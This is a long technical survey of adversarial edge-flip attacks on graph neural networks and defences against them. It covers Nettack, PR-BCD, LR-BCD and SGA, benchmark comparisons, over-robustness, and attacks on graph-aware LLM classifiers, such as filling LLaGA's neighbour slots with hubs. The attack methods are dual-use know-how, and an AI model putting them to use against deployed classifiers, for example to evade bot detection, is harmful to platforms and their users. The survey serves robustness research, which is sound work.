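PR-BCD needed little adaptation because it follows the gradient of whichever model it attacks. Cosine-GCN showed some robustness to transferred flips, but under the direct attack it did slightly worse than a plain GCN. The block held 0.007% of the graph's node pairs, and the search sampled at most 1.4% of them. The test covers one defence and one random seed, so it shows that a small block can expose a weak defence on a large graph but provides little evidence about stronger defences.

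### Replies on behalf of the defences

Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that transferred attacks matter for security because a real attacker seldom knows the defence in detail. Results from these attacks show how well a defence works against an attacker who knows nothing about it. But some fitted attacks need very little knowledge. To get past Jaccard-GCN, an attacker only has to guess that the platform removes links between dissimilar accounts.

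Another reply is that the study found the defences it tested weak but did not show that defence is impossible. It left out adversarial training, in which a model trains on a graph that an attack alters afresh at each step, partly because earlier gains seemed to come from other techniques. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) confirmed this in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*. The earlier version by Xu and colleagues got most of its robustness from also training on guessed labels for the test nodes, which were produced from the clean graph.

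In the usual set-up, the test nodes are already in the training graph, so a model can store the clean graph and use it in place of whatever the attacker supplies. Such a model is perfectly robust without having learned to resist attacks. Gosch and colleagues therefore kept the test nodes out of training.

They also used a more flexible network, GPRGNN, which learns how much weight to give to nodes at each distance. On Citeseer, PR-BCD attacked each model directly with a budget of 25% of the test nodes' links:

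| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 72.0% | 38.0% |
| GCN, adversarial training | 72.0% | 43.8% |
| Soft Median GDC | 72.9% | 52.6% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 72.6% | 64.3% |

A stronger attack could still lower these figures, so the researchers also calculated certificates, which guarantee that no set of flips up to a given size can change a label. The method takes a majority vote over many randomly altered copies of the graph. For three added edges, it guaranteed correct labels for about 71% of nodes with the adversarially trained GPRGNN and 1.7% with the GCN. The guarantee applies to the voting version of each model and is statistical, at a 5% significance level.

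Adversarial training is therefore an exception to the 2022 findings, although the published evidence comes mostly from small graphs. However, according to *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026), most defences are still heuristic, have no guarantees and may fail against newer attacks.

### When the flips change the right answer

An adversarial example is supposed to leave the correct label unchanged. With images, a person can check that the altered picture still shows a cat. Nobody can check a graph of thousands of nodes by eye, so researchers have used a small limit on the number of changed edges as a substitute for this check.

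The eight-node example shows why that is doubtful. After Nettack's four flips, only node 0's own features still indicate class A, so a model that predicts B may not be wrong.

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues studied the question on synthetic graphs, where they could calculate the best possible answer. Their generator, the contextual stochastic block model, works in three steps:

1. Give each node one of two classes at random.
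2. Draw its features from a bell curve centred on its class. The two centres are K standard deviations apart, so a larger K makes the features more informative.
3. Link each pair of nodes with probability 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't.

The link probabilities give each node about 3.2 links to its own class and 0.7 to the other, as in Cora. Since the researchers know these rules, they can calculate a node's more likely class from its features, its links and the other nodes' labels. A classifier that always picks that class is Bayes-optimal, meaning no method can be right more often.

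Gosch and colleagues proved that an attacker changes this classifier's answer fastest by adding links to the other class or deleting links to the node's own class. Every such flip counts equally. It divides the odds of the original class by

[ p(1 − q) ] / [ q(1 − p) ]

where p and q are the two link probabilities. With 0.63% and 0.15%, the factor is about 4.2.

Suppose the links in the eight-node graph follow the same probabilities, and node 0's features lie exactly at the centre of class A. Before the attack, its links favour class A by 18 to 1, and its features multiply those odds by e^(K²/2), which is 3.1 for K = 1.5 and 90 for K = 3. The table goes through Nettack's four flips.

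| Flips made | Margin in the linear model | Odds of class A, K = 1.5 | Odds of class A, K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 56 to 1 | 1,630 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.552 | 13 to 1 | 385 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.265 | 3.1 to 1 | 91 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.74 to 1 | 22 to 1 |
| 4 | −0.388 | 0.18 to 1 | 5.1 to 1 |

With K = 3, class A remains the better answer throughout, so the fourth flip causes a real error. With K = 1.5, class B becomes the better answer at the third flip, but the linear model still predicts A until the fourth flip changes its prediction to B.

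### How often the best answer changes

For each value of K, Gosch and colleagues generated ten graphs of 1,000 nodes and added 1,000 target nodes to each, one at a time. They linked each target to the most similar nodes of the other class and checked whether the best classifier's prediction for the target changed. The last four columns show the share of targets whose prediction changed.

| K | Best accuracy from features alone | Best accuracy with links | 1 flip | 2 flips | Flips equal to degree | Degree + 2 |
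|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0% | 90.3% | 11.2% | 31.2% | 60.0% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 76.5% | 93.1% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 49.1% | 92.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 6.2% | 21.9% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 3.2% | 9.1% |

The last column uses the budget from the main Nettack experiments of 2018. When Nettack itself chose the flips at that budget, the share was 89.8% for K = 1.5. Some of the targets that Zügner and colleagues counted as fooled may therefore have been nodes whose altered links did indicate another class.

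This objection applies much less to attacks with small budgets. A target in these graphs has about four links, so one flip is roughly a quarter of its degree. At K = 1.5, one flip changed the best answer for only 6.8% of targets. The objection does not easily explain PR-BCD's success on ogbn-arxiv with a budget of 25% of each target's degree.

How much the objection matters also depends on the purpose of the attack. In these experiments the "true" label means the best guess from the available data, and a forged link doesn't change the fact being guessed. If a bot acquires a hundred human friends, a platform that labels it human is still wrong. But the synthetic graphs show that beyond a certain number of flips, no classifier with the same data could be expected to do better, so misclassification beyond that point is poor evidence of a flaw in GNNs.

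### Over-robustness

By the same reasoning, a model can also err in the other direction. Gosch and colleagues call a model over-robust at a node if it agrees with the best classifier on the clean graph but keeps its answer after the best answer has changed. The linear model in the eight-node example is over-robust after three flips when K = 1.5. One cause is that the best classifier gives as much weight to a deletion as to an addition, while deleting one of node 0's links on the clean graph barely changes the linear model's margin.

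To measure this, they counted how many flips each prediction withstood, relative to the node's degree, and calculated what share of that robustness came after the best answer had changed. These are the shares for K = 0.5, with a budget equal to the degree:

| Attack | GCN | GAT |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the most similar nodes of the other class | 30.3% | 29.2% |
| Random links to the other class (DICE) | 29.2% | 27.9% |
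| SGA | 16.9% | 26.6% |
| Nettack | 11.4% | 15.1% |
| GR-BCD | 7.6% | 9.2% |

A strong attack usually changes the model's predicted label before the optimal label changes, which leaves little room for over-robustness. GR-BCD, which used each model's own gradients, left the least room.

This partly answers the objection. Gosch and colleagues found that ordinary robustness scores ranked the models much as the corrected scores did under GR-BCD, but that the ranking could reverse under DICE. Label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the links, looked like the least robust method, but after the correction it was the most robust for K of 0.5 or less. Both objections thus support testing with a strong attack fitted to the model.

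On real graphs nobody knows the best classifier, so the evidence is indirect. On Cora-ML, Gosch and colleagues linked papers to similar papers from one other class. Half of the papers that started with a single link kept their predicted label after more than ten added links. The researchers suspect over-robustness but can't prove it. On both synthetic and real graphs, applying label propagation to a GCN's predictions reduced this excess robustness without a meaningful loss of accuracy.

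Over-robustness is also a problem on social networks. If an attacker takes over a genuine account and starts using it like a bot, an over-robust detector will keep labelling it genuine.

### Nettack's degree test

Nettack's test on the degree distribution, meant to keep attacks hard to notice, doesn't ensure that nodes' correct classes stay the same. In a counterexample from Gosch and colleagues, an attacker takes one link between two class-A nodes and another between two class-B nodes, and swaps their ends so that both links join different classes. Every node keeps its degree, and the attacker can repeat the swap until most links join nodes of different classes.

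Replacing edges 0–1 and 6–7 with 0–6 and 1–7 in the eight-node graph is such a swap. Every node keeps its degree, so Nettack's statistic Λ is exactly zero. But nodes 6 and 7 now link only to class A nodes, and their margins fall from 1.0 to −0.06, so the linear model mislabels both.

Gosch and colleagues ran Nettack with and without its degree distribution test on synthetic graphs whose degrees follow a power law. The test made almost no difference to over-robustness. Mujkanovic and colleagues left the test out of their attacks because the degree distribution describes the whole graph and has no clear connection to the label of any one node.

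### A budget for every node

In the adversarial-training paper, Gosch and colleagues note that a global attacker, limited only by a shared budget, can use many flips on one node. They calculate that a 5% budget on Cora-ML allows 798 changes, while the average node has 5.68 links. The 798 seems to count each undirected edge twice, but 399 flips is still 70 times the average degree. When they ran PR-BCD with budgets of 10% and 25%, most of the nodes it successfully attacked had received more flips than their original number of links.

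Their remedy was locally constrained randomized block coordinate descent (LR-BCD), which adds a limit for each node. It runs like PR-BCD except for the projection. Finding the closest weights that respect thousands of separate limits is a hard problem, so LR-BCD uses a greedy rule instead:

1. Sort the flips in the block by weight, largest first.
2. Accept a flip if the total budget and the budgets of both its nodes have room.
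3. If one of them is nearly full, accept only as much of the flip as fits.

Suppose the flips 0–3, 0–4 and 1–4 have weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the total budget is 2 and each node may have one flip. PR-BCD subtracts 0.067 from each weight, so the weights of node 0's flips still add up to 1.57, which is over its limit. LR-BCD keeps the full weight of 0–3, reduces 0–4 to at most the 0.1 that node 0 has left, and then keeps the full weight of 1–4. It applies the same rule to whole flips to produce the final graph.

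Like PR-BCD, LR-BCD scales with the block size, but its block must contain at least as many node pairs as the graph has nodes. For a network of a million users, that means at least a million pairs.

Gosch and colleagues limited the flips at each node to half its degree, rounded down, except on ogbn-arxiv, where they used a quarter. On the eight-node graph, the half-degree limit allows one flip at each triangle node and none at nodes 6 and 7. No permitted combination of flips lowers any node's margin below 0.25, so the linear model still classifies every node correctly.

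A GCN was much less protected on real graphs. The table shows its accuracy after each attack, with budgets set as a share of the test nodes' links.

| Graph | Clean | PR-BCD, 10% | LR-BCD, 10% | PR-BCD, 25% | LR-BCD, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 72.0% | 51.7% | 54.7% | 38.0% | 45.3% |
| Cora-ML | 82.5% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 38.0% | 48.5% |
| PubMed | 77.4% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 39.3% | 52.8% |

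On Cora-ML, the limit reduced the damage by only 1.8 points at the smaller budget and 10.5 points at the larger one, so most of the GCN's loss doesn't depend on rewiring whole neighbourhoods. But a limit of half the degree doesn't guarantee that the right answer stays the same. At K = 1.5, two flips changed it for about a fifth of the synthetic targets, which had about four links each.

Per-node limits also affected adversarial training. On a small friendship network, a GPRGNN trained against attacks without these limits learned to ignore the links almost entirely, which made it robust but defeated the purpose of using a graph. When trained with the limits, it kept using the links. Gosch and colleagues conclude that the right limit depends on the application. On a social network, it would depend on how many links a real attacker could add to or remove from a single account.

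## The three attacks compared under one protocol, 2026

Ngo and colleagues allowed one to five edge flips per target, regardless of its degree, which is roughly how some platforms might limit every account to a handful of new links. They tested seven attacks under the same conditions: Nettack, FGA, PR-BCD, PGD, SGA, GOttack and a simple baseline of their own. Every test targets a single node, so the results don't cover PR-BCD's other use, the global attack.

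### How the benchmark works

Ngo and colleagues object that earlier papers tested attacks on victim models with fixed settings, sometimes on a single split of the data, and often gave the new attack better conditions than its rivals. Their own procedure is the same for every attack:

1. Split the nodes at random into 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing.
2. Train the victim model with every combination of settings on a list, such as the number of layers and the learning rate, and keep the combination with the best validation accuracy on the clean graph. The list for the GCN has 2,187 combinations.
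3. Choose 50 test nodes that the model labels correctly: the ten with the most links, the ten with the fewest, the ten with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest, and ten at random.
4. Attack each target separately and check its label on the altered graph (evasion). Then retrain the model on that graph and check again (poisoning).
5. Run steps 3 and 4 three times on each of five splits.

Each misclassification rate therefore covers 750 attacks. The project took 453,461 training runs, of which 354,501 were used for step 2 and similar tuning of the surrogates.

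All the targets are correctly classified before the attack, so every evasion success comes from the altered edges. Under poisoning, the model is retrained from new random weights, which can by itself change the predicted label of a low-margin node. Some of the poisoning success rates may include nodes that changed label for this reason.

None of the attacks has access to the victim's weights. SGA chooses its flips using the linear model, and the others use a GCN (for Nettack, presumably one without ReLU, as in the original attack). This is a big change for PR-BCD, which in the 2021 tests used the weights of the GCN it was attacking but here is almost always a transfer attack.

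Four of the six graphs are the citation networks Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and ogbn-arxiv. The other two, Squirrel and Chameleon, are networks of Wikipedia pages about each animal, joined by hyperlinks. Ngo and colleagues classify Cora, Citeseer and PubMed as homophilic, meaning that linked nodes mostly share a class, and the two Wikipedia networks as heterophilic, meaning that linked nodes mostly belong to different classes. The Wikipedia networks are also much denser, with about 42 edges per node in Squirrel and 16 in Chameleon, compared with about two in Cora.

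### Results on undefended models

This table shows the share of targets that each attack fooled on a GCN with a single flip, under evasion.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-random baseline | 13.2% | 15.2% | 10.9% | 24.9% | 21.9% |
| FGA | 27.9% | 25.5% | 35.6% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| Nettack | 29.6% | 28.1% | 33.7% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| PGD | 29.3% | 25.5% | 34.1% | 47.7% | 44.0% |
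| PR-BCD | 32.1% | 34.5% | 29.6% | 69.9% | 58.0% |
| SGA | 26.3% | 23.5% | 34.3% | 52.0% | 45.5% |
| GOttack | 28.5% | 25.6% | 35.9% | 13.3% | 23.5% |

On Cora, PR-BCD fooled 19 more of the 750 targets than Nettack did. Both attacks' success rates varied by about four or five percentage points from run to run, so the ranking on any one citation network is weak evidence on its own. The ranking also changes between networks. PR-BCD leads on Cora and Citeseer but does worse than the five other real attacks on PubMed.

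Nettack was the strongest evasion attack in 36 of the 48 combinations of citation network, victim and budget (two to five flips). Ngo and colleagues ranked the seven attacks from 1 (most targets fooled) to 7 in each test and averaged the ranks. The table combines their detailed results for evasion and poisoning across all undefended victims.

| Attack | Average rank, homophilic | Average rank, heterophilic |
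|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 1.64 | 6.98 |
| FGA | 3.10 | 1.88 |
| GOttack | 3.35 | 5.86 |
| PR-BCD | 3.88 | 2.88 |
| SGA | 4.40 | 3.84 |
| PGD | 5.35 | 3.42 |
| Near-random baseline | 6.27 | 3.14 |

Nettack is best on the homophilic graphs and last on the heterophilic ones. The paper's discussion gives slightly different heterophilic ranks, with FGA at 1.92 and Nettack at 5.48. The 5.48 doesn't match the detailed results, where Nettack comes last in nearly every test.

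It is unclear why Nettack performed so poorly. On Squirrel it fooled about 2% of the GCN's targets with either one flip or five. The linear surrogate can't be the whole explanation, because SGA also uses one and fooled 52.0% with a single flip. GOttack, which uses Nettack's scoring, was the next weakest, which suggests a shared cause, perhaps the scoring itself or their preference for new neighbours with few links, but these are guesses. Nettack's degree test may also have excluded useful flips.

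### How well the flips transfer

PR-BCD did best when the victim was a GCN, like its surrogate. The benchmark has three other undefended victims, GraphSAGE, GIN and PNA, which combine the neighbours' features in different ways. These are the misclassification rates on Cora after five flips and retraining:

| Attack | GCN | GIN | GraphSAGE | PNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | 65.1% | 72.3% | 63.9% | 71.2% |
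| Nettack | 63.1% | 71.9% | 70.9% | 74.9% |
| PGD | 58.5% | 54.8% | 53.6% | 57.5% |
| PR-BCD | 63.7% | 66.8% | 61.5% | 59.3% |

FGA, Nettack and PR-BCD are within two points of one another on the GCN, but PR-BCD trails Nettack by more than 15 points on PNA. Ngo and colleagues attribute PR-BCD's weaker results to differences between the victim and its surrogate. But FGA also uses a GCN surrogate and transfers much better. PGD and PR-BCD, the two attacks that build up fractional edges, transfer worst to PNA. This may be because hundreds of rounds of optimisation fit the flips too closely to one set of weights, but the benchmark doesn't isolate this effect.

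The results also bear on the old disagreement over whether FGA or Nettack is stronger. Chen and colleagues found in 2018 that FGA clearly beat Nettack on a GCN, and that its lead shrank on other models. In the benchmark, after five flips on Cora under evasion, FGA is one point ahead on the GCN (64.7% against 63.7%) but behind on GIN (55.5% against 65.2%), GraphSAGE (55.3% against 63.7%) and PNA (62.8% against 68.8%). An attacker who didn't know the victim's architecture would have done better with Nettack on Cora.

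### Results on ogbn-arxiv

Only SGA, PR-BCD and the baseline finished every test on ogbn-arxiv within the 120-hour limit, and only with two victims. The table shows the evasion results.

| Victim and attack | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, baseline | 16.0% | 30.7% | 36.0% | 38.0% | 36.7% |
| GCN, PR-BCD | 23.3% | 34.0% | 38.0% | 40.7% | 39.3% |
| GCN, SGA | 36.7% | 48.7% | 56.0% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
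| GraphSAGE, baseline | 16.7% | 27.3% | 33.3% | 29.3% | 34.7% |
| GraphSAGE, PR-BCD | 20.7% | 24.7% | 22.0% | 24.7% | 28.0% |
| GraphSAGE, SGA | 40.7% | 56.0% | 63.3% | 72.0% | 71.3% |

These rates come from one split and 150 attacks each, so they are rougher than the others, but SGA's lead is far too large to be due to chance. With five flips on the GCN, SGA fooled 88 targets, PR-BCD fooled 59 and the baseline fooled 55. PR-BCD gained almost nothing after the third flip, and on GraphSAGE it was weaker than the near-random baseline at every budget except one flip.

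### The near-random baseline

The baseline, L¹D-RND, uses no surrogate, gradients or labels. For each flip, it adds or deletes an edge with equal probability.

- To add one, it draws a random sample of the nodes not yet linked to the target and links the target to the node with the most links in the sample.
- To delete one, it samples the target's original neighbours and removes the one with the highest influence score. The score adds up the absolute feature values of that neighbour and of all the nodes linked to it.

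On the eight-node graph, any edge the baseline added to node 0 would do about as much damage as Nettack's first flip, because all the nodes not linked to it are in class B. On a real network, some of the sampled nodes share the target's class, and the baseline cannot avoid them.

The baseline chooses well-connected nodes, which looks like a poor strategy against a standard GCN because a GCN shrinks their influence. This fits the baseline's last place on the citation networks. But against PNA, which combines neighbours in several ways at once, the baseline was the strongest of all seven attacks on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed with a one-flip budget under evasion. On Cora it fooled 33.2% of PNA's targets, compared with 28.5% for Nettack.

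Ngo and colleagues tested the parts of the baseline separately. The full baseline beat random flips in 84% of the settings, so the degree and influence rules help. A version that only added edges was often stronger than the full baseline. They conclude that connecting a target to hubs can by itself badly distort the information that reaches it.

On Squirrel, three flips by the baseline fooled 72.8% of the GCN's targets, more than any of the optimised attacks did. Results for a single flip varied widely, with a mean of 24.9% and a standard deviation of 33 points. One reason may be the coin toss, because deleting one of a page's many links probably does little. The tuned GCN could also use the sum, average or maximum of neighbours' features, so on some splits it may not have reduced the hubs' influence in the usual way.

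### Defended models and transferred flips

The benchmark also covers nine defences. The table shows five of the attacks' results on Cora with two flips, again under evasion. Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked RGCN, GNNGuard and GRAND, among other defences, in 2022. RUNG, a newer defence, reduces or removes the weight of edges between nodes with very different features.

| Attack | GCN, no defence | GNNGuard | GRAND | RGCN | RUNG |
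|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-random baseline | 22.5% | 9.7% | 63.5% | 29.6% | 25.9% |
| FGA | 46.1% | 11.9% | 14.4% | 45.9% | 21.7% |
| Nettack | 49.6% | 13.1% | 30.0% | 52.1% | 28.4% |
| PR-BCD | 53.9% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 58.0% | 24.5% |
| SGA | 44.7% | 12.8% | 17.5% | 43.1% | 17.6% |

GNNGuard is by far the hardest to fool. Averaged over the three smaller citation networks and all seven attacks, its misclassification rate rises from about 5% with one flip to 18% with five. RGCN gives almost no protection, and PR-BCD fools it more often than it fools the undefended GCN.

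Ngo and colleagues call GRAND the second-best defence, which is fair if one averages over attacks. But a defender should worry most about the strongest attack, and the baseline fooled GRAND on 63.5% of the targets with two flips, a higher rate than any attack achieved against the undefended GCN. On the three citation networks, the baseline was the most effective attack on GRAND in 26 of 30 tests. Ngo and colleagues suggest that defences may be designed for carefully optimised flips and handle simple, varied ones badly.

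These results don't settle whether GNNGuard is robust, because none of the attacks in the table took its filter for dissimilar nodes into account. Ngo and colleagues did run PR-BCD directly on two defended models, RGCN and ElasticGNN, but not on GNNGuard. They found little difference from the transferred version. With one flip on Cora, the direct attack was weaker on RGCN, at 27.7% against 32.4% for the transferred attack. An attacker with the victim's weights should normally do at least as well as one without them, so the direct attack may have been poorly tuned for these models.

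On Chameleon, GNNGuard's misclassification rate was zero for every attack at every budget. Linked pages there tend to have different features, so GNNGuard deleted all the edges. Attacks that only flip edges then can't affect the model, but the model also no longer uses the graph. The misclassification rate doesn't reflect any accuracy lost this way, because it counts only targets that the model labelled correctly before the attack.

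The Squirrel results for GNNGuard look unreliable. Four attacks have the same 35.73% rate at every budget, under both evasion and poisoning, so these errors probably don't come from the flips. On PubMed, FGA and PGD have a rate of exactly zero against another defence, NoisyGNN, at every budget, while Nettack fools 60.5% of the targets with five flips. The two zeros are more likely to come from failed runs than from a perfect defence.

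### The target's degree

Nodes with few links were much easier to fool. Ngo and colleagues averaged the misclassification rates of Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD over the four undefended victims, again under evasion:

| Links at the target | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 79% | 71% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
| 7 | 50% | 31% |
| 10 | 31% | 35% |
| 14 | 6% | 0% |
| 15 | 18% | 1% |

The decline is uneven beyond about ten links, where the results vary widely. Across the three smaller citation networks, each attack fooled undefended models on only 5% to 28% of the targets chosen for their high degree.

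This follows from the fixed budget. If a paper has two links, five flips can replace all its neighbours, but if it has 50, they can change at most a tenth of them. On a social network, where accounts commonly have hundreds of links, five flips would change an even smaller share. Ngo and colleagues make a similar point about real networks in general, whose average degree is much higher than Cora's.

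Like the Nettack paper, many papers choose some targets by margin and others at random. Adding the two degree groups to these targets lowered the attacks' success by 9.8 points on average. The drop was about 7 points on Cora and Citeseer and 15 on PubMed. For PR-BCD with two flips against the GCN on PubMed, it was 26 points.

High-degree targets may also explain why the success rates level off. Nettack fools the GCN on 55.7% of PubMed targets with two flips, 57.5% with three and 58.7% with four or five. If an attack always failed on the ten targets with the most links and the ten with the highest margins, and always succeeded on the other 30, its success rate would be 60%.

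### Tuning the victim

Tuning the victim model changed misclassification rates by 5.2 points on average, but the direction varied. On Cora and Citeseer, tuned models were generally easier to fool than models with fixed settings. With five flips and retraining on Cora, SGA's misclassification rate was 20.8 points higher against a tuned GIN than against one with fixed settings. On PubMed, tuned GraphSAGE models were harder to fool, and Nettack's rate was 18.5 points lower.

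Tuning the models also weakened the baseline attack. On GIN and GraphSAGE, its success dropped by about nine points on average, which lowered its rank by nearly three places. Simple attacks can therefore look stronger than they are when tested on badly tuned models.

The benchmark tunes every model, including the defended ones, for accuracy on the clean graph, whereas Mujkanovic and colleagues had tuned defences for robustness. Tuning for clean accuracy is closer to what a company would do if it weren't thinking about attackers. A company expecting attacks might choose settings that make the same defence work better, so the benchmark may understate how well the defences can perform.

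### Why the 2018 results look so different

In 2018, a GCN attacked with Nettack correctly labelled only 1% of the targeted nodes on Cora-ML, and 5% of those with more than 100 links. In the benchmark, 36% of targets on Cora are still correctly labelled after five Nettack flips, as are most targets with many links.

The choice of targets explains little of the gap on Cora. When Ngo and colleagues left out the degree groups, the rate for Nettack with five flips on the GCN rose by only 3 points, from about 64% to 67%. Tuning the victim model changed the same rate by half a point.

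The budget is the most likely reason for most of the rest, but this is an inference. The 2018 budget grew with the target's degree, so for a node with 100 links it was about 20 times the benchmark's largest budget. The benchmark shows that nodes with more links are harder to attack when the budget is fixed, but it has no matching runs with a budget that grows with degree. This explanation fits the fixed-budget test by Chen and colleagues, in which Nettack failed on most of the best-connected nodes of PolBlogs. Two smaller differences could also matter. The 2018 version of Nettack seems to have changed features as well as edges, and Cora-ML is a slightly different network from Cora.

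### Why SGA now beats PR-BCD

In the 2021 comparison on ogbn-arxiv, with a budget of a quarter of each target's links, PR-BCD fooled the GCN on 92% of targets and SGA did so on 58%. The benchmark reverses the order, with SGA at 58.7% and PR-BCD at 39.3% after five flips. For a paper with the average number of links, five flips are more than a quarter of its links, so a smaller budget does not obviously explain the reversal.

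PR-BCD has lost its main advantage, access to the victim's weights. On Cora, its flips transfer badly to some other models, but on ogbn-arxiv the effect is an inference, because the benchmark has no direct PR-BCD attack on that network. The loss of access can't explain the whole reversal, because SGA also transfers its flips, from a linear model to a GCN, and still wins by 19 points.

Part of the explanation may also be that PR-BCD depends on the particular weights of its surrogate. In 2021, retraining the GCN on ogbn-arxiv was enough to weaken PR-BCD's flips. SGA chooses its flips on a linear model, so they may rely more on patterns that any model would learn. The benchmark's GCNs can also have two, three or four layers, so the surrogate and the victim can differ in depth. These explanations have not been tested directly.

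The benchmark's high-degree targets probably lowered both attacks' rates on ogbn-arxiv, since some papers there have very many links. In 2021, a budget of a quarter of the degree would have given the attacker many flips for such papers. But both attacks faced the same targets, so this doesn't explain why SGA is ahead.

Ngo and colleagues also write, incorrectly, that Geisler and colleagues didn't compare PR-BCD with Nettack, even on small graphs. The 2021 paper's detailed results compare the two attacks on Cora ML and Citeseer, where they were close. PR-BCD had the victim's weights in that test too, so the benchmark is still the first to compare the two attacks on equal terms.

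### Classifiers that use language models

Newer node classifiers often include a large language model (LLM) that reads the text attached to a node, such as a paper's abstract or a user's profile. Two studies have tested whether attacks designed for GNNs still work on these classifiers.

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues (2025) attacked two systems in which the LLM itself makes the prediction. In both, the LLM's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the projector, a small network that translates the graph into input for the LLM. LLaGA lists a node's neighbours, and their neighbours, in a fixed-length sequence. GraphPrompter encodes the graph with a GNN and also gives the LLM the node's text.

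They allowed the attacker to change 10% of the edges and ran Nettack on one node after another, so the results aren't comparable with the benchmark's results for one to five flips. They also ran Metattack, the global poisoning attack. The table gives LLaGA's accuracy.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Nettack, poisoning | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
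| Nettack, evasion | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Metattack, poisoning | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Metattack, evasion | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The flips did far more damage under evasion than under poisoning. Metattack had shown the opposite pattern on an ordinary GCN, because it worked mainly by corrupting the weights during training. Most of LLaGA's weights never change. Retraining the projector on the altered graph may even reduce the damage, because the projector can learn to handle the altered sequences, whereas one trained on the clean graph processes them for the first time at prediction.

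Olatunji and colleagues found LLaGA more fragile than GraphPrompter, and they suggest that GraphPrompter benefits from the node's text, which edge flips don't change. But on PubMed, Nettack under evasion lowered GraphPrompter's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.81, a larger drop than LLaGA's.

They also found an attack that needs no gradient. LLaGA's sequence has room for a fixed number of neighbours at each step, ten in the original design, and it fills any empty places with placeholders. An attacker can take those places by linking the target to distant nodes. When the new neighbours were several different hubs, accuracy under evasion fell to 0.30 on Cora, 0.24 on Citeseer and 0.76 on PubMed. Metattack under evasion did less damage on Cora and Citeseer, though slightly more on PubMed. As with the near-random baseline, attaching targets to hubs could beat a more elaborate method. Nodes with few links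 have the most empty places, so they should be the easiest to attack this way.

The second study, *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, tested a different design, in which a language model turns each node's text into features and an ordinary GNN makes the prediction. Its 24 victim models combine eight ways of producing the features with three GNNs (GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE). The attacks on the graph's edges include three targeted and three global ones. The victim models lost a smaller share of their accuracy than a baseline with simple text features such as word counts, and the gap was clearest when the attacker changed many edges.

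The LLMs may have seen the labels of well-known datasets like Cora during training, which would make them look more robust than they are. To check, the researchers included a citation network released after many of the models, and found no systematic link between label leakage and the gains in robustness. They attribute the gains to features that carry more information about each node's class. This agrees with results from Gosch and colleagues on synthetic graphs, where an attacker needed more edge flips to change the best answer when the features were more informative.

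All the attackers in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* knew the graph, the text and some of the labels, but not the victim model's architecture or weights. The paper's evidence for robustness therefore comes from transferred attacks, a type of test that made earlier defences look stronger than they were.

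## Time and memory on large social graphs

Ngo and colleagues describe ogbn-arxiv as small by industry standards, but in their benchmark Nettack and GOttack were too slow to finish on it within the 120-hour limit, and FGA and PGD needed more than 44 GB of GPU memory.

Much depends on whether an attack stores the full (dense) adjacency matrix, at 4 bytes per entry, or a sparse list of the existing edges, at 20 bytes each. Geisler and colleagues calculated both sizes for their test graphs:

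| Graph | Nodes | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 19,717 | 1.56 GB | 1.77 MB |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 115 GB | 23 MB |
| ogbn-products | 2.4 million | 24 TB | 2.5 GB |
| Papers100M | 111 million | 49 PB | 32 GB |

A dense attack needs several times as much memory as the adjacency matrix alone, because it also stores gradients and intermediate results. Geisler and colleagues put the memory for a dense attack on PubMed at around 20 GB and estimate that PGD would need about 1 TB on ogbn-arxiv.

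### How the costs grow

The next table shows how time and memory grow with problem size, leaving out constant factors. It combines formulas from Geisler et al. and Zügner et al. and adds the time and memory needed to run the model, but not to train it. Here n is the number of nodes, m the number of edges, Δ the budget, E the number of epochs, b the block size, th the number of nodes within two hops of the target, and k the number of nodes PPRGo uses for each prediction.

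| Attack | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack, direct | Δ × n × th | m |
| FGA with a dense matrix | Δ × n² | n² |
| PGD | E × n² | n² |
| GR-BCD on a GCN | E × (b + m) | b + m |
| PR-BCD on a GCN | E × (b log b + m) | b + m |
| PR-BCD on PPRGo, one target | E × (b log b + bk) | bk |
| SGA, one target | Δ × edges in the subgraph, at worst Δ × m | edges in the subgraph, at worst m |

Nettack needs little memory but scores every possible new neighbour of the target, and each score involves the target's two-hop neighbourhood. FGA and PGD calculate a gradient for all n² entries of the adjacency matrix, FGA once per flip and PGD once per epoch. SGA's time and memory use depend on the size of the subgraph around the target. It also calculates gradients for links to every node of the rival class, though it can do this in batches.

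PR-BCD's computation time comes from running the model in every epoch, and a GCN has to process all m edges each time. Ngo and colleagues write that PR-BCD's time does not depend on the number of nodes or edges, but that is true only of the search itself.

### Measured times

Ngo and colleagues timed the attacks on single nodes. The PubMed columns give the total time for 50 targets. The ogbn-arxiv column gives the time for one target and one flip, excluding the 4 to 13 seconds needed to train the surrogate.

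| Attack | PubMed, one flip | PubMed, five flips | ogbn-arxiv, per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-random baseline | 1.8 s | 1.6 s | 0.1 s |
| FGA | 14 s | 59 s | out of memory |
| SGA | 18 s | 20 s | 0.5 s |
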